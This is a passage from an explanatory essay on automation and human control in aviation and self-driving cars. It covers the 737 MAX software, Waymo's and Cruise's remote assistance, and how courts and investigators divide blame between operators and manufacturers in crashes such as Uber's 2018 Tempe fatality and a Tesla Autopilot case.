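Shneiderman, a computer scientist, thinks much of this dispute rests on a false choice between automation and human control. He now puts them on separate axes, so a design can score highly on both. The ten levels run along a single line, which makes each step towards the computer look like a step away from the person, and he admits that his own textbook had presented the subject this way. A surgical robot, for example, automates fine movements but gives the surgeon more precise control. An airbag needs high automation and almost no human control, because nobody could react in time.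 Playing the piano is the opposite case, because people want to do it themselves.

This correction helps most when the machine is carrying out what the person wants. If a pilot pulls the nose up while a computer pushes it down, one has to override the other, and adding a second axis does not determine which. Shneiderman's examples also show how hard the choice can be. He praises the rule that blocks reverse thrust until the landing gear senses the ground, but a similar rule left the Lufthansa crew at Warsaw with less distance to stop.

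In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, pilots had too little feedback and the software had too much authority. According to Hollnagel and Dekker, Boeing meant the software to smooth out differences from earlier 737s, and insisted that pilots moving from those models needed no extra training. The software pushed the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing had not told pilots or airlines about it. Boeing's revised version, which American regulators approved in November 2020, compares two sensors, acts only once for each high reading and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

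Because Boeing fixed both problems together, the record of the revised aircraft can't show which mattered more. The better remedy probably depends, in most cases, on how fast the failure develops. Feedback seems better for slow failures, and limits on the machine's authority for fast ones. On the 747, a message that the autopilot was working unusually hard would have given the crew time to find the failing engine. But pilots at low altitude have little time to use an explanation when the machine keeps pushing the nose down.

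### Does anyone need to watch?

In 1989 Norman recommended that machines clever enough to take over but unable to handle everything be made either less intelligent or more so. Norman (2014), in *The Human Side of Automation*, applied this to cars. He called himself a fan of completely automated driving and expected it to reduce deaths dramatically, but he thought the stages before it were dangerous because drivers with nothing to do would stop paying attention. A driver may have only one or two seconds to work out what has gone wrong, whereas an airline crew at cruising height may have minutes. His emphasis had changed since 1989. The earlier paper blamed poor feedback, but in 2014 he summarised it as a warning that people grow complacent when automation works nearly all the time.

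Google had reached a similar conclusion from its own trials. In 2013 it let employees use cars that drove themselves on motorways but needed a person to watch. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, formerly Google's car project, said in 2017 that cameras had recorded the employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. The company gave up on the product and worked on cars that would never need a passenger to take over.

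Other specialists doubted that anyone could skip the middle stage so easily. Strauch's review of Bainbridge quotes Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", which is that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its operators are to know what is happening and be able to take over. Endsley thought better displays and a careful choice of automation could improve operators' chances of doing so, and she did not conclude that designers should remove the operators. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, was more sceptical about the cars themselves. EE World quotes her as saying that until self-driving cars can reason about uncertainty at least as well as people, they will be only partly capable and possibly very dangerous.

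Strauch expected regulators and the public to insist on human operators until developers could credibly assure them that a system had no hidden faults, which he thought impossible for the time being. This prediction was too strong for cars. Waymo has carried passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, because regulators accepted a good record even though no one has shown that its software is free of faults.

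In 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury. That figure comes from the company itself and rests on very few crashes. The distance is also too short to establish a difference in deaths, since there are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads and average drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over 56.7 million. Even so, no comparable benefit has appeared for cars that a driver has to supervise.

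People still work in these services, but they do a different job. In an ambiguous situation, a Waymo car can request help from a remote worker, who might say whether a lane is closed. The company says that the car stays in control throughout and can reject the advice. Cruise, a rival that General Motors later closed, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If 20 cars each need help 3% of the time, one assistant is busy for 60% of a shift on average. The work is steady, and the assistant doesn't have to watch for rare faults.

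One weakness of remote assistance is that many cars may need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first sent requests to remote workers to confirm this. Waymo said that the requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion. One assistant for 20 cars works well if the cars need help at different times, but requests pile up when the same problem affects all of them.

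A more serious weakness is that a car won't request help if its software fails to detect a problem. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A remote worker who responds only when the car requests help could not have prevented the dragging.

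So Endsley and Cummings were right that people would still be needed, though, as the developers argued, they need not be monitors. How widely this solution applies depends on what a machine can do when it cannot determine how to proceed. A car can usually stop, and a reactor can often shut down safely, but an airliner has to keep flying. Norman suggested that, until cars are fully automated, drivers should keep making the larger decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to go, while the car steers and brakes. This would give drivers something to do, but someone who chooses the route may still miss a stopped car.

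### Who answers for overreliance?

When a person monitoring an automated system misses a failure, investigators and courts have to decide who is to blame. The simplest answer is the monitor, particularly if they ignored clear instructions. Communications of the ACM's *Making Automation Work* quotes Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying "there is no such thing as operator error." In her view, such accidents happen because designers overlooked something important about the whole system.

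Some of the best evidence for Leveson's view comes from accidents in which different crews made the same mistake. Strauch, a former accident investigator, describes three landings in which pilots thought the automatic throttle was controlling their speed and did not notice that it wasn't.

| Landing | What happened to the speed | Why the throttle did not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 | 30 knots too fast | It malfunctioned |
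| Amsterdam, 2009 | Fell to 107 knots instead of 144 | It malfunctioned |
| San Francisco, 2013 | About 20 knots too slow | It had changed mode after the pilots reduced thrust |

Investigators had publicly reported the first crew's mistake long before the other two crews repeated it. The airline in the San Francisco accident discouraged its pilots from flying by hand, and neither they nor their instructors knew that the throttle could stop controlling speed in this way. Blaming each crew separately would miss what the accidents had in common. But three accidents in about thirty years are a tiny share of all landings, so most crews must have caught the problem or never encountered it.

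Leveson's statement goes too far if it means that users are never at fault. The BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia was drunk, speeding through a work zone and apparently holding a phone. Better design might have saved the people she hit, but she also made several choices that no designer forced on her. If drivers never had to answer for such choices, they would have less reason to watch the road.

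The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with people who get the blame but had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes although the machines had given them confusing information. Elish's idea explains how blame can be misplaced, but not how much an operator deserves in a particular case, which depends on what that person could have seen and done.

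A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how difficult it can be to assign responsibility. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at her phone. She had the time and the controls to act, so she was not simply blamed for something outside her control. But Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and had switched off the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

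Uber relied on one person to do a job that decades of research suggested people would do badly. This is the strongest argument for holding institutions responsible, and it resembles Ben Green's objection to laws that require human oversight of algorithms. An employer can reply that the employee broke clear instructions. That reply would be more convincing if the employer had tested how well its monitors paid attention and had changed the job when their attention lapsed.

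Hollnagel and Dekker object that people also blamed the users after the 737 MAX crashes. They want designers to talk to workers long before an accident and ask what gets in their way and which of their instructions is the stupidest. This is sensible advice for preventing accidents, but when one happens, a court still has to decide who is liable.

Courts can divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025 a Miami jury considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot had dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her companion. The driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would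 appeal.

How a court divides the cost of a crash between driver and manufacturer affects what manufacturers build. Suppose a better driver-monitoring camera adds $100 to the cost of making a car and prevents one crash, with $5 million of harm, for every 20,000 cars that have it. The camera then prevents $250 of harm per car, more than it costs. But a manufacturer that expects to pay only a third of the damages would save about $83 per car, less than the camera costs. Making the manufacturer pay all the damages would solve that problem, but drivers would have less reason to be careful. Punitive damages or a minimum standard for driver monitoring could give manufacturers a reason to fit the camera while keeping drivers liable for their share.
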